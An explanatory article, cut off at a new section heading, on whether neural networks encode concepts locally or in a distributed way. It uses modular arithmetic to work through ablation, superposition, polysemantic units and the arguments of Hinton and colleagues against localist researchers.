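# Local and distributed encoding of concepts in neural networks, and what modular arithmetic shows about it

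## Hidden units, activation patterns and the modular addition task

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small calculating elements, called units. Programmers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the connections between units until the outputs are right. A trained network can add 5 to other numbers or complete sentences about Paris, although nobody chose what each unit should do. Does such a network have one unit for 5 and another for Paris?

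Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call the simplest scheme, one computing element for each entity, a local representation. They write that it is easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it, and that many people therefore assume it is the best way to use such a network. In distributed encoding, a concept such as the number 5 or Paris is a pattern of activity over many units that also help represent other concepts. To find out which scheme training produces, we need some vocabulary and a test case small enough to inspect completely.

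### Units, weights and activation patterns

A unit holds a single number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A negative weight lowers the total, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as inhibition. Units are arranged in layers. The input layer takes the data, the output layer gives the answer, and any layer in between is a hidden layer.

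A very small network illustrates all of this numerically. It adds a and b, each of which is 0 or 1, and starts again from 0 when the sum reaches 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. It has four input units, for "a is 0", "a is 1", "b is 0" and "b is 1". Two of them are always on (activation 1) and the other two off (activation 0). There are two hidden units, H1 and H2. H1 has weight 1 from each "is 1" input and weight 0 from the others. H2 has weight 0.5 from each "is 1" input and −0.5 from each "is 0" input. The single output unit computes H1 − 2 × H2 and, for simplicity, applies no ReLU.

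| a | b | Totals arriving at H1 and H2 | Activation pattern [H1, H2] | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and −1 | [0, 0] | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | [1, 0] | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | [1, 0] | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | [2, 1] | 0 |

The fourth column shows the activation patterns, each of which is a list with one number per hidden unit. A layer of 512 units gives a list of 512 numbers for each input. Even in this small example, no hidden unit stands for the answer 1. H1 is active when the answer is 1, but it is twice as active for 1 + 1, where the answer is 0.

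The input to this network is two one-hot lists joined end to end. A one-hot list has one position for every possible symbol, with a 1 at the symbol that is present and 0 everywhere else. If the symbols are the numbers 0 to 6, then 5 is [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0]. Cities can be encoded the same way, with one position for Paris. The researcher chose to use one unit per entity in the input and one unit per possible answer in the output. Training determines the encoding in the hidden layer, so the open question is whether that layer also uses one unit per entity.

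When a one-hot list is multiplied by a layer's weights, only the weights from the active position affect the result. In the small network, the symbol 1 contributes [1, 0.5] to the two hidden totals and the symbol 0 contributes [0, −0.5]. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network learns for a symbol and uses in its place. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with 24 hidden units that picks out one column of weights for a and one for b, adds the two columns, and sets the negative results to 0.

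Other networks have a separate embedding layer in front. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It first turns each number into a list of 128 learned values, and a later layer has 512 hidden units. Having a separate embedding can affect training. Pearce and colleagues' network learned to handle unseen sums only after they split at least one of its weight matrices into an embedding and a second matrix. The network in Swaroop's *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) learned to do this without such a split, but it differed in other ways too, with 256 hidden units and separate weights for a and b.

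### Directions, subspaces and ablation

An activation pattern is also a point in space. If the small network's H1 is plotted on the horizontal axis and H2 on the vertical axis, the patterns [0, 0], [1, 0] and [2, 1] are three points. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of units. The output unit uses the direction (1, −2), and a pattern's value along it is 1 × H1 − 2 × H2. This value is the answer to the sum, which neither H1 nor H2 gives alone. For this reason, Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes units from features. Units are part of the architecture, whereas a claim that the network uses some feature, or variable, is a hypothesis, and the feature may lie along a direction that combines many units.

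Several directions span a subspace, which contains every pattern formed by adding multiples of them. Two directions span a plane. In a layer of 512 units, a plane takes up only two of the 512 dimensions, but every unit may contribute to it.

To learn whether a network uses a unit, a direction or a subspace, researchers ablate it, which means removing it and seeing what goes wrong. The simplest way is to hold a unit at 0. With H2 at 0, the small network gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 for its four sums. It still adds, but it no longer wraps round. A common alternative is to hold the unit at its average, which for H2 is 0.25. The outputs are then −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so all four change. Because the result depends on the replacement value, a report of an ablation should give that value.

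The measured effect of removing part of a network depends on the metric. Nanda and colleagues tested a connection that carries signals past the hidden layer of their transformer by replacing its values first with zeros and then with their average. Accuracy did not change either time. The loss, which is the error score that training reduces, rose from 0.24 millionths to 0.91 millionths with zeros and 0.73 millionths with the average. These increases are large relative to the original loss, but the loss was still tiny, and they concluded that they could ignore the connection.

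Setting a direction or subspace to zero takes one more step, because no single unit corresponds to it. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, first transform the pattern into new coordinates where the chosen subspace has its own axes. They set those coordinates to zero and map the result back to the original units. Doing this to the direction (1, −2) with a rotation changes the pattern [1, 0] to [0.8, 0.4] and leaves [0, 0] and [2, 1] unchanged. The output is now 0 for every sum, although both hidden units are active for three of the four inputs.

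The example also shows a weakness of the method, since the intact network never produces the pattern [0.8, 0.4]. Zhao lists this as a risk of such interventions, because an artificial pattern may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the feature. An ablation that destroys a skill shows only that the network needed the ablated part for that skill under the test conditions. Negative results are also informative. When Swaroop switched off all the hidden units whose input weights showed no clear repeating pattern, accuracy changed by an average of 0.0004 over 15 training runs, so those units were evidently idle or nearly so.

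### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps round at a fixed number p. The inputs a and b run from 0 to p − 1, and the output is the remainder of a + b after division by p, written (a + b) modulo p. Clocks do this with 12: five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With p = 7, 5 + 4 makes 9, and 9 − 7 leaves 2. (The word "modular" has a second, unrelated use in this field. A modular network is one with separable parts that support different functions, and that is what Saha and colleagues mean by it. A network can do modular addition without being modular.)

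The whole task for p = 7 fits in one table, with a down the side and b along the top.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | **5** | 6 |
| 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 | 6 | **0** |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 | **6** | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | **4** | 5 | 6 | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | **0** | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| 5 | 5 | **6** | 0 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
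| 6 | **6** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 |

There are p² pairs, which is 49 for p = 7. Experiments use larger primes, such as 97, which gives 9,409 pairs, and 113, which gives 12,769. The researcher picks some pairs at random for training and holds out the rest for testing. Nanda and colleagues and Swaroop both trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, which at p = 7 is about 15, shown in bold. The network has to predict the other 34. One of these is 4 + 5, and its reverse, 5 + 4, is among the training pairs. Seeing 5 + 4 automatically gives the network the answer to 4 + 5 only if the design treats a and b alike, as Pearce and colleagues' network does by using the same weights for both. With separate weights, the network has to learn during training that the order makes no difference.

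Grokking is a jump in a network's accuracy on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on held-out pairs took close to a million steps to catch up.

The delay depends on the share of pairs used for training. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on only 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs, because with larger shares they reach the general solution without the delay.

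### What the task offers

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) calls modular addition a standard testbed for studying what networks learn and how they represent it internally. One reason is that the correct computation is known. As Zhao points out, a network can fit its training pairs either by storing them one by one, like a lookup table, or by carrying out a rule that covers the entire addition table. Researchers can distinguish the two by testing the network on held-out pairs. Because these come from the same table as the training pairs, a failure can't be blamed on unfamiliar material. Knowing the rule also gives researchers something definite to look for in the hidden layer, and in networks that generalise they have often found activations that follow repeating waves as a or b increases.

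Researchers can also run the network on every input. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) contrasts such finite, complete datasets with ordinary ones, whose examples come from a distribution that is often unknown. For *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), the researchers record the hidden layer as a table with one row for each of the p² inputs and one column for each hidden unit. For a network of the size that Swaroop used, the table holds about 2.4 million numbers, which a computer can easily handle. If somebody claims that a certain unit responds only to 5, researchers can use the table to check the claim against every sum, with or without a 5. They can check a similar claim about Paris in a language model only on a sample, because the number of possible texts is unlimited.

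In the one-hot input, the lists for 5 and 6 differ in exactly two positions, as do the lists for 5 and 60. The input therefore contains no information that 5 lies next to 6, or even that the symbols are numbers. Power and colleagues describe them as abstract symbols without internal structure, whose properties the network can learn only from how they combine with one another. So if the hidden patterns for 5 and 6 are related in an orderly way, that order came from training, not from the input format.

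### What the task leaves out

Mikhail Belkin, who studies neural network theory at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine (*How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?*) that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything else that networks do. Nanda and colleagues also caution that their transformer solved one simple task with one mechanism, and that analyzing it still took a great deal of manual work.

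The standard task has no noise. Swaroop added some by giving up to 30 per cent of the training pairs a wrong answer, and accuracy on held-out pairs fell from above 99.9 per cent to below 1 per cent. This made only the answers unreliable. The inputs stayed perfectly clear, unlike a photograph taken in fog. The task also has no ambiguity, because each pair has one right answer. The word "Paris", by contrast, may refer to the French capital, a town in Texas or a Trojan prince, and only the context can settle which.

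For the question about units, the most serious gap is probably that the numbers have so few properties. Paris is a capital, lies on the Seine, has two million inhabitants and hosted the Olympic Games in 2024, and none of these facts follows from the others. In the addition task, the only property of 5 is its place in the table. Being odd or smaller than 6 has no effect on the answers. Power and colleagues note that addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication modulo p (with 0 left out) have the same table with the symbols renamed, so a network that receives abstract symbols has no information to distinguish the two.

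The numbers are also all equally common, since each appears in the same number of pairs, whereas real concepts vary in frequency. According to Zhao, frequency affects how a network stores a feature: rare features can share directions with little harm, because they seldom occur together, while common ones need cleaner directions of their own. A network that spreads 5 over many units is therefore good evidence that training can produce such a code without it being designed in, but much weaker evidence about how networks store a real concept such as Paris.

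## What counts as local or distributed encoding

Hinton and colleagues call an encoding distributed if each concept is represented by many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. These two conditions usually occur together, but an encoding can meet one without the other, as four ways of encoding the numbers 0 to 6 show.

| Code | Many units per number? | Many numbers per unit? |
|---|---|---|
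| One unit per number (one-hot) | No | No |
| Three identical units per number, 21 in all | Yes | No |
| A single unit whose activation is the number itself | No | Yes |
| Three on/off units that write the number in binary | Yes | Yes |

Only the binary code is distributed in Hinton and colleagues' sense. Using a single unit with seven levels may seem like cheating. Hinton and colleagues warn in a footnote against allowing activations of unlimited precision, because one unit could then hold an infinite amount of information.

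Other authors use "distributed" differently. The philosopher Tim van Gelder classified their uses in 1991, and the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises his classification. Some authors call a representation distributed if it is merely extended, meaning that it takes up many units. Representing each number with three identical units would qualify. So would a mental image laid out over an area of the brain, though the chapter remarks that calling such an image distributed would be odd. Van Gelder wanted a stronger condition, which he called superposition, where several contents use the same resources. He noted that superposition comes in degrees, since two concepts may share all their units or only a few.

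The shared resources may be weights as well as units. The small network in the previous section uses one set of weights for all four of its sums, and no weight is used only for 1 + 1. Van Gelder's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), sets the strictest condition, that a single state must represent many contents at the same time. Weights meet this condition, but the binary pattern for 5 doesn't, because it represents only 5 while it is active. Researchers today use "superposition" more narrowly, for codes with more features than dimensions, so "sharing" is a safer name for van Gelder's idea.

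### Sparse and compact codes

A code is sparse if only a few of its units are active at a time, whether or not different concepts share units. In a one-hot code, which is as sparse as possible, each concept has its own unit. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, discusses an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe that some people also call sparse. It has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle activates two units. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 units cover 100 kinds of object, and each unit is active for ten of them.

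Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, arranged codes along a line from punctate, with one unit per concept, to holographic, where every concept is a pattern over all the units in the system. Feldman thought the brain could use neither extreme. It has too few neurons to give one to every combination of properties, and in a holographic code two concepts presented together would garble each other. He settled on a compact code, in which each concept is overlapping activity in about 3 to 100 units. He also cited David Willshaw's calculation that, in a network of a million units, a concept can use about 20 units before such garbling makes a memory unreliable.

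Feldman complained that people used "distributed" for everything from a hologram to a code where two units help represent a concept, and that the term was no longer useful. He disagreed with Hinton and colleagues less than their terms suggest. Hinton and colleagues expected a brain to have separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module, so they weren't proposing a hologram-like code across the whole brain. If the number 5 activates 20 units out of a thousand, and each of the 20 also responds to several other numbers, they would call the code distributed, while Feldman would call it compact, a category he treats as punctate for simplicity. The number of units per concept and the number of concepts per unit describe the code better than either label.

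### Codes that are hard to classify

Even a one-hot code is local only for the concepts its designer had in mind. If it has one unit for each number from 0 to 6, the concept "even" has no unit of its own and corresponds to the four units for 0, 2, 4 and 6.

The reverse happens if the units stand for sets, such as one unit for "even", one for "smaller than 3" and one for "multiple of 3". The number 0 turns on all three, 2 turns on "even" and "smaller than 3", and 5 turns on none. All seven numbers get different patterns. Hinton and colleagues describe codes of this kind, in which an item is the intersection of the sets whose units are active. The "even" unit is a local code for evenness and also part of a distributed code for 2.

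Hinton concludes in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that every code is local for something, because every neuron must represent something. "Distributed" describes a relation between two sets, such as concepts and neurons. He compares it to calling an object "moving", which makes sense only relative to something else. A commentary in a psychology journal, *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000), likewise holds that almost all representations have both local and distributed aspects. The same layer may therefore encode 5 locally but not "odd", or the reverse.

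In a binary code, inactive units must count as part of the pattern. *Learning to See Analogies* (Blank, 1997), a thesis on a network that learns analogies, uses three on/off units for the eight numbers from 0 to 7. The pattern for 4 is [1, 0, 0], with a single active unit, as in a one-hot code. But that unit is also on for 5, 6 and 7, and only the two zeros rule those numbers out. If inactive units didn't count, 0, whose pattern is [0, 0, 0], would use no units at all.

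Two units are enough to encode the numbers 0 to 6 if their activations can take intermediate values. One way is to space the numbers equally round a circle, with a at [cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)]. Then 0 is [1, 0], 1 is [0.62, 0.78] and 5 is [−0.22, −0.97]. Both units are used to encode every number, so they are shared as much as possible, although "many units per concept" here means two. Blank also gives a two-unit code for these numbers, with arbitrary values such as [0.1, 0.5] for 0. Both codes fit the definition of "distributed", but neighbouring numbers are neighbouring points on the circle, whereas in Blank's code 0 is closer to 2 than to 1. A distributed code therefore may or may not give similar concepts similar patterns.

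Finally, a unit might fire only for Paris but be one of 300 that do. Anyone who recorded from it alone would take it for the only Paris unit. The layer has many units for each concept, and no unit is shared between concepts, so van Gelder would call the code merely extended. Under Hinton and colleagues' definition, it is neither distributed nor, strictly, local. Feldman treats such copies as a slight variation on the punctate code. He calculated that with three or five copies of each neuron, the chance of a given concept losing two of them to cell death in a lifetime is about one in ten million.

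### A code that a rotation makes local

The definitions come into open conflict over the following code, in which four concepts, A to D, use four units.

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | [1, 0, 0, 0] |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | [0, 1, 0, 0] |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | [0, 0, 1, 0] |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | [0, 0, 0, 1] |

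The patterns are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), each divided by 2 so that its length is 1. All four units help represent each of the four concepts, so the code is about as distributed as possible by Hinton and colleagues' definition.

Blank defines the terms differently, calling a scheme localist if all its patterns are orthogonal and distributed if they are not. Two patterns are orthogonal if multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the products gives 0. For A and B the total is 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and the other five pairs also give 0, so the code is local by Blank's definition.

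The last column of the table shows why the two definitions diverge. The rotation replaces the four activations x₁ to x₄ with four new values:

- y₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) / 2
- y₂ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄) / 2
- y₃ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄) / 2
- y₄ = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄) / 2

For B, y₂ is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1. In each of the other three formulas, two terms are positive and two are negative, so they sum to 0. B becomes [0, 1, 0, 0], and the whole code becomes one-hot. All lengths and angles stay the same, so the four points have the same positions relative to one another in both codes. This is why Olah calls a rotated local code a trivial kind of distributed representation.

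Blank's definition is useful for asking whether concepts interfere with one another. Hinton and colleagues point out that orthogonal patterns prevent interference, but also prevent the automatic generalisation between similar items that they value in distributed codes. But we can't tell from orthogonality what happens when a unit fails. Losing a unit in the one-hot version wipes out one concept, whereas setting any single unit to 0 in the original version changes each of the four y values by at most 0.25, and the largest still belongs to the right concept.

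### Whether the unit axes are special

If the next layer only takes weighted sums, it can use the original code or a rotated version equally well, because rotating its weights to match keeps the output the same. The units are then just one possible set of axes, and nothing about the computation makes them better than another set. In Olah's terms, the layer has no privileged basis.

A ReLU on each unit replaces every −0.5 in the original code with 0, but it leaves the one-hot code unchanged because that code has no negative values.

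| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The patterns are no longer orthogonal. The dot product of A and B is now 0.5, and that of B and C is 0.25. If B is present, the old formulas give 0.5 for both y₁ and y₂, so they don't show whether the concept is A or B. Other weights still identify each concept. For example, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ is 1 for B and 0 for the rest, and −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is 1 for A and 0 for the rest. But the two codes are no longer rotated copies of each other, because rotating and then applying a ReLU gives a different result from applying a ReLU and then rotating.

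Feldman used this point in 1986 against people who argued that punctate and holographic codes were the same thing seen along different axes. He wrote that the linear algebra doesn't apply because each unit's output has a threshold. He added that a single change of axes can give every concept its own axis only if the concepts are independent, which limits how many concepts there can be.

So a nonlinearity on each unit makes the unit axes special, but they need not match concepts. In the table above, no unit responds to B alone. Experiments are needed to test whether training tends to line concepts up with units, and the answer may depend on the measure. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree that concepts need not line up with units, but they found that the hidden units in language models are as sparse a set of features as those of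 sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding directions that are each active on few inputs.

### Superposition and polysemantic units

The rotated code has four concepts and four units, so each concept can have its own direction at right angles to the others. A fifth concept would make this impossible. Superposition, in today's sense, means encoding more features than there are dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the superposition hypothesis as the claim that the hidden layers of AI models do this.

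*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the idea in small networks with artificial data. One network was trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions, followed by a ReLU. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, such networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

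An example shows why rarity helps. Suppose the directions for features 1 to 5 lie in order round a circle, 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, we take the pattern's value along its direction. If only feature 1 is on, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying a ReLU leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, which removes the interference. If features 1 and 3 are on together, their readings are only 0.19 each, while feature 2, which is off, has a reading of 0.62. After the same subtraction and ReLU, only feature 2 is above 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), another review, states that superposition helps mainly when features are sparse and a nonlinearity can remove the noise.

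Whether a layer uses superposition depends on what we count as its features. The circle code puts seven numbers into two units. If each number is a separate feature, there are seven features in two dimensions, and the code is in superposition. If the only feature is position on a circle, it needs only the two dimensions it has, and there is no superposition. The same question arises with three binary units, whose eight patterns can represent either three properties that occur in any combination or eight unrelated items that never occur together. Both strategies are called distributed. Olah calls the first composition and the second superposition, and argues that they compete for the same patterns.

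A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses the word "unrelated". The "even" unit isn't polysemantic, because the four numbers it responds to share a property. A unit that responds to Paris and to tax law is polysemantic unless somebody finds a connection between them, so the classification depends partly on the researcher's ingenuity.

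Finding polysemantic units is not enough to establish superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns, because superposition is only one possible cause of them. Another is rotation. If A to D are unrelated concepts, all the units of the rotated code are polysemantic even though there are enough dimensions for every concept. A third is chance. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that random starting weights can assign two features to the same unit, and that the unit can stay polysemantic even when there are more units than features.

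| Code | Distributed, as Hinton and colleagues define it? | Superposition? | Polysemantic units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 units for Paris and nothing else | No | No | No |
| Units for "even", "smaller than 3" and "multiple of 3" | Yes, for the numbers | No, if the features are the three properties | No |
| Four unrelated concepts in the rotated code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Five unrelated features in two units | Yes | Yes | Yes |

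### Selectivity, decodability and ablation

Researchers use three main measurements to classify the code in a trained network. Selectivity is how much more strongly a unit responds to one concept than to others. A strict version subtracts the unit's strongest response to anything else from its response to the concept. Decodability is how well a decoder, usually a linear probe (a weighted sum with a cut-off), can tell from the activations whether the concept is present. The third measurement is the effect of ablating a unit or direction.

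Restricting the decoder to a weighted sum matters because a more powerful decoder might compute the answer itself. The inputs of the small network in the previous section fully determine its answer, but no weighted sum of those inputs equals the answer. Such a sum would have to be 0 for 0 + 0 and 1 + 1, and 1 for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. The first two cases together use each of the four input weights once, and so do the last two, so both pairs would have the same total, but the correct answers add up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. In the hidden layer, the weighted sum H1 − 2 × H2 does give the answer.

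The three measurements can give different results. In the rotated code after the ReLU, a weighted sum identifies B perfectly, but no unit is selective for B by the strict measure. Unit 3 responds equally to A and B, unit 1 responds to everything, and units 2 and 4 do not respond to B.

Unit 1 has an activation of 0.5 for all four concepts, so it has no selectivity, and a decoder can't tell the concepts apart from this unit alone. But the weights that identify the concepts still depend on it. If we set it to 0 when B is present, the A and B outputs are both 0.5, and the network can't choose between them. C and D also become impossible to tell from A. If we instead hold the unit at its average, 0.5, nothing changes. Ablation can therefore make the unit look vital for three of the four concepts or useless, depending on the replacement value.

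The disagreement is reversed for the 300 Paris units. Each unit is perfectly selective for Paris and enough by itself to decode it. Removing one unit has no effect, but removing all 300 destroys the concept.

High decodability can also suggest features that a network doesn't use. Olah's example is a local code with one unit for each combination of shape and colour. A probe can detect red by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and so on. He doubts that the network should count as having a "red" feature, since each unit stands for a particular coloured shape. The probe's success shows that the information is in the network, but the researcher may have combined it.

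Removing single units from small trained networks has caused both diffuse and specific damage. Hinton and colleagues trained a network to link 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen meanings through 20 shared units, and it answered correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. After they removed one shared unit, the network typically made slightly more errors on several strings and did not lose any one string completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, it failed 140 times, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of another string. LibreTexts describes a later experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained a network on a logic problem and removed its 16 hidden units one at a time. The more local a unit's function was, the more severe and specific the damage was. This pattern would not hold in a layer with 300 Paris units, where removing even the most selective unit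 would do no damage.

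## The arguments for distributed encoding and the localist replies

Local codes are easy to read, but Hinton and colleagues argued that distributed codes need fewer units, carry new knowledge over to similar cases automatically, and make it easier to add concepts. Their main opponents today are the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Mike Page, known as localists, who think that brains and some trained networks have units dedicated to particular things. Localists have replies to all three arguments and make one of their own, about holding several items in mind at once.

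| Argument | Mathematical premise | Empirical premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Units with large, overlapping ranges locate an item more precisely than the same number of narrow units | Few items occur at once, and similar items call for similar responses | Distributed codes need fewer units |
| Generalisation | A change to a unit's outgoing weights affects every concept that uses the unit | Similar concepts share units and tend to share properties | Distributed codes extend new knowledge to similar cases without extra machinery |
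| New concepts | In a large network with sparse random connections, hardly any unit has a given set of links | The brain has such connections and grows few new ones | Adding a pattern is easier than finding a suitable unit |
| Several items at once (localist) | In some distributed codes, different pairs of items add up to the same pattern | Brains and networks must hold several items in the same units | Dedicated units suit such tasks better |

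### Efficiency and coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues start with a dot on a plane and units that are either on or off. Each unit has a receptive field, the zone where a dot turns it on. In a local code the fields are small and don't overlap. With 100 units they form a 10 by 10 grid, and a dot that moves straight across the plane turns on ten units in turn, so the code distinguishes ten positions along the line.

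A local code needs many more units to keep the same accuracy when a feature has more dimensions. For example, a short edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe. A grid of a million units distinguishes only ten values of each number, and distinguishing twenty takes 64 times as many units. In general, the accuracy of a local code in k dimensions grows only with the kth root of the number of units.

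In coarse coding the fields are large circles, scattered at random, that overlap. A position now corresponds to the whole set of units that are on, and this set changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a field. To find the accuracy, we count the edges that a straight line crosses:

1. The line passes through a field if the field's centre lies within one radius, r, of the line.
2. On a plane, those centres lie in a strip of width 2r. With n fields scattered evenly, the number in the strip is proportional to n × r.
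3. The line crosses the edge of each of these fields twice, on the way in and on the way out, so the accuracy is also proportional to n × r.
4. In k dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder around the line. Its length is fixed and its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so its volume is proportional to r^(k−1). The accuracy is therefore proportional to n × r^(k−1).

If the plane measures 1 by 1 and the 100 fields have a radius of 0.2, the strip is 0.4 wide and contains about 40 centres. The pattern changes about 80 times as the dot crosses the plane, compared with ten positions for the grid. For the edge with six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. Wider fields make the combined pattern much more precise about where the feature is, even though each unit alone is less precise. Narrow units also convey less information, as information theory measures it. An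 on/off unit conveys at most one bit, when it is on half the time, whereas one that is on 1 per cent of the time conveys about 0.08 bits.

The derivation assumes a single dot. When several dots are close together, each field contains more than one of them and the pattern no longer shows where they are. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest that a field's diameter should roughly equal the distance between features that occur together, so fields of radius 0.2 suit dots about 0.4 apart. If features are so dense that half the units of a local code would be on, coarse coding can only do worse than the local code.

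Coarse coding also limits what the next layer can do. Neighbouring positions turn on nearly the same units, so if the next layer adds up the effects of those units, it will respond to neighbouring positions in nearly the same way. The method is therefore useful only if the right response to a feature is about the average of the right responses to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues think this is nearly always true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale, but it is false of spelling, since "cat" and "cot" have unrelated meanings.

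They therefore worked out whether shared units can link words to arbitrary meanings. In their model, each hidden unit responds to a set of w words, and each word turns on u hidden units. A feature of meaning, such as "is an animal", comes on only if every active hidden unit has at least one word with that feature in its set. The word's own features always come on, but a wrong one also comes on if each of the u sets happens to include another word that has it. The probability of this is (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u, where p is the proportion of words with that feature.

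If 1 per cent of words have a given feature of meaning, each word activates 100 hidden units and each unit responds to 200 words, the network needs half as many hidden units as words. The chance that a word without the feature activates it by mistake is then about one in two million. With 400 words per unit, the chance rises to 16 per cent. If a tenth of all words have the feature, a mistake is practically certain even with 200 words per unit. So words can share units even when similar words have unrelated meanings, provided that each feature of meaning is rare. Whether real meanings consist of such features is an empirical question, and Hinton and colleagues call the assumption contentious.

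Localists can accept all of this mathematics. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, Page (2017) calls a model localist for a class of things, such as words, if each familiar member of the class has at least one unit that responds to it more than to anything else. He does not reject distributed representation as such. A model that is localist for words may encode the position of an edge coarsely and still have a unit for "cat". It may also have several units for "cat", which makes the code even less efficient.

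### Generalisation

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Hinton and colleagues produce this effect by dividing the units into two groups. Every species of ape has the same pattern in the first group and its own pattern in the second.

Suppose, for example, that each kind of ape turns on four units, two shared by all apes and two of its own. An output unit adds up the weights from the active units to estimate whether the ape likes onions, from 0 for no to 1 for yes. All weights start at 0. Learning that chimpanzees like onions raises the weights from their four units to 0.25 each. Gorillas turn on two of those four units, so their estimate rises to 0.5, even though the network was given no facts about gorillas.

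Suppose the network then learns, in small steps, that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, while it keeps training on the fact about chimpanzees. The shared weights fall to 0.125, and the estimate for gorillas falls to 0.25. The network now treats liking onions as mostly specific to chimpanzees. If it instead learns that gibbons and orangutans like onions too, the shared weights rise to 0.375 and the estimate for gorillas rises to 0.75.

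The arithmetic depends on the overlap between the patterns, which someone or some process has to produce. Hinton and colleagues list choosing good patterns among the difficult unsolved problems. And if apes don't share their tastes, transferring what was learned about one ape to another is interference.

In a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections has no effect on the gorilla unit. Localists usually answer this with spreading activation, in which each unit partly activates the units for similar concepts. Thinking of gorillas then partly activates the chimpanzee unit, and with it the knowledge about onions. Hinton and colleagues describe this as an extra process, but they concede that the two kinds of system are hard to distinguish, since a concept activates many units in both. They write that the distinction almost disappears in a model McClelland published in 1981. The main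 difference left is a single unit that serves as a "handle" for the concept, which makes it easy to attach a name. The onion example is a good argument for overlapping activity, but it doesn't rule out dedicated units.

However, when patterns overlap, new learning can overwrite old knowledge that uses the same weights, an effect called catastrophic interference. In 1995 McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly suggested that the brain therefore has two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly in sparse, separate patterns, while the cortex learns slowly with overlapping patterns and generalises. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, doubt that generalisation needs distributed codes. One of their examples is a reading program with hand-made units for letters and letter groups, which can pronounce an invented word such as "blap"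 because all of its parts are familiar. However, the program's code is local only for these parts and is distributed for whole words.

### Room for new concepts

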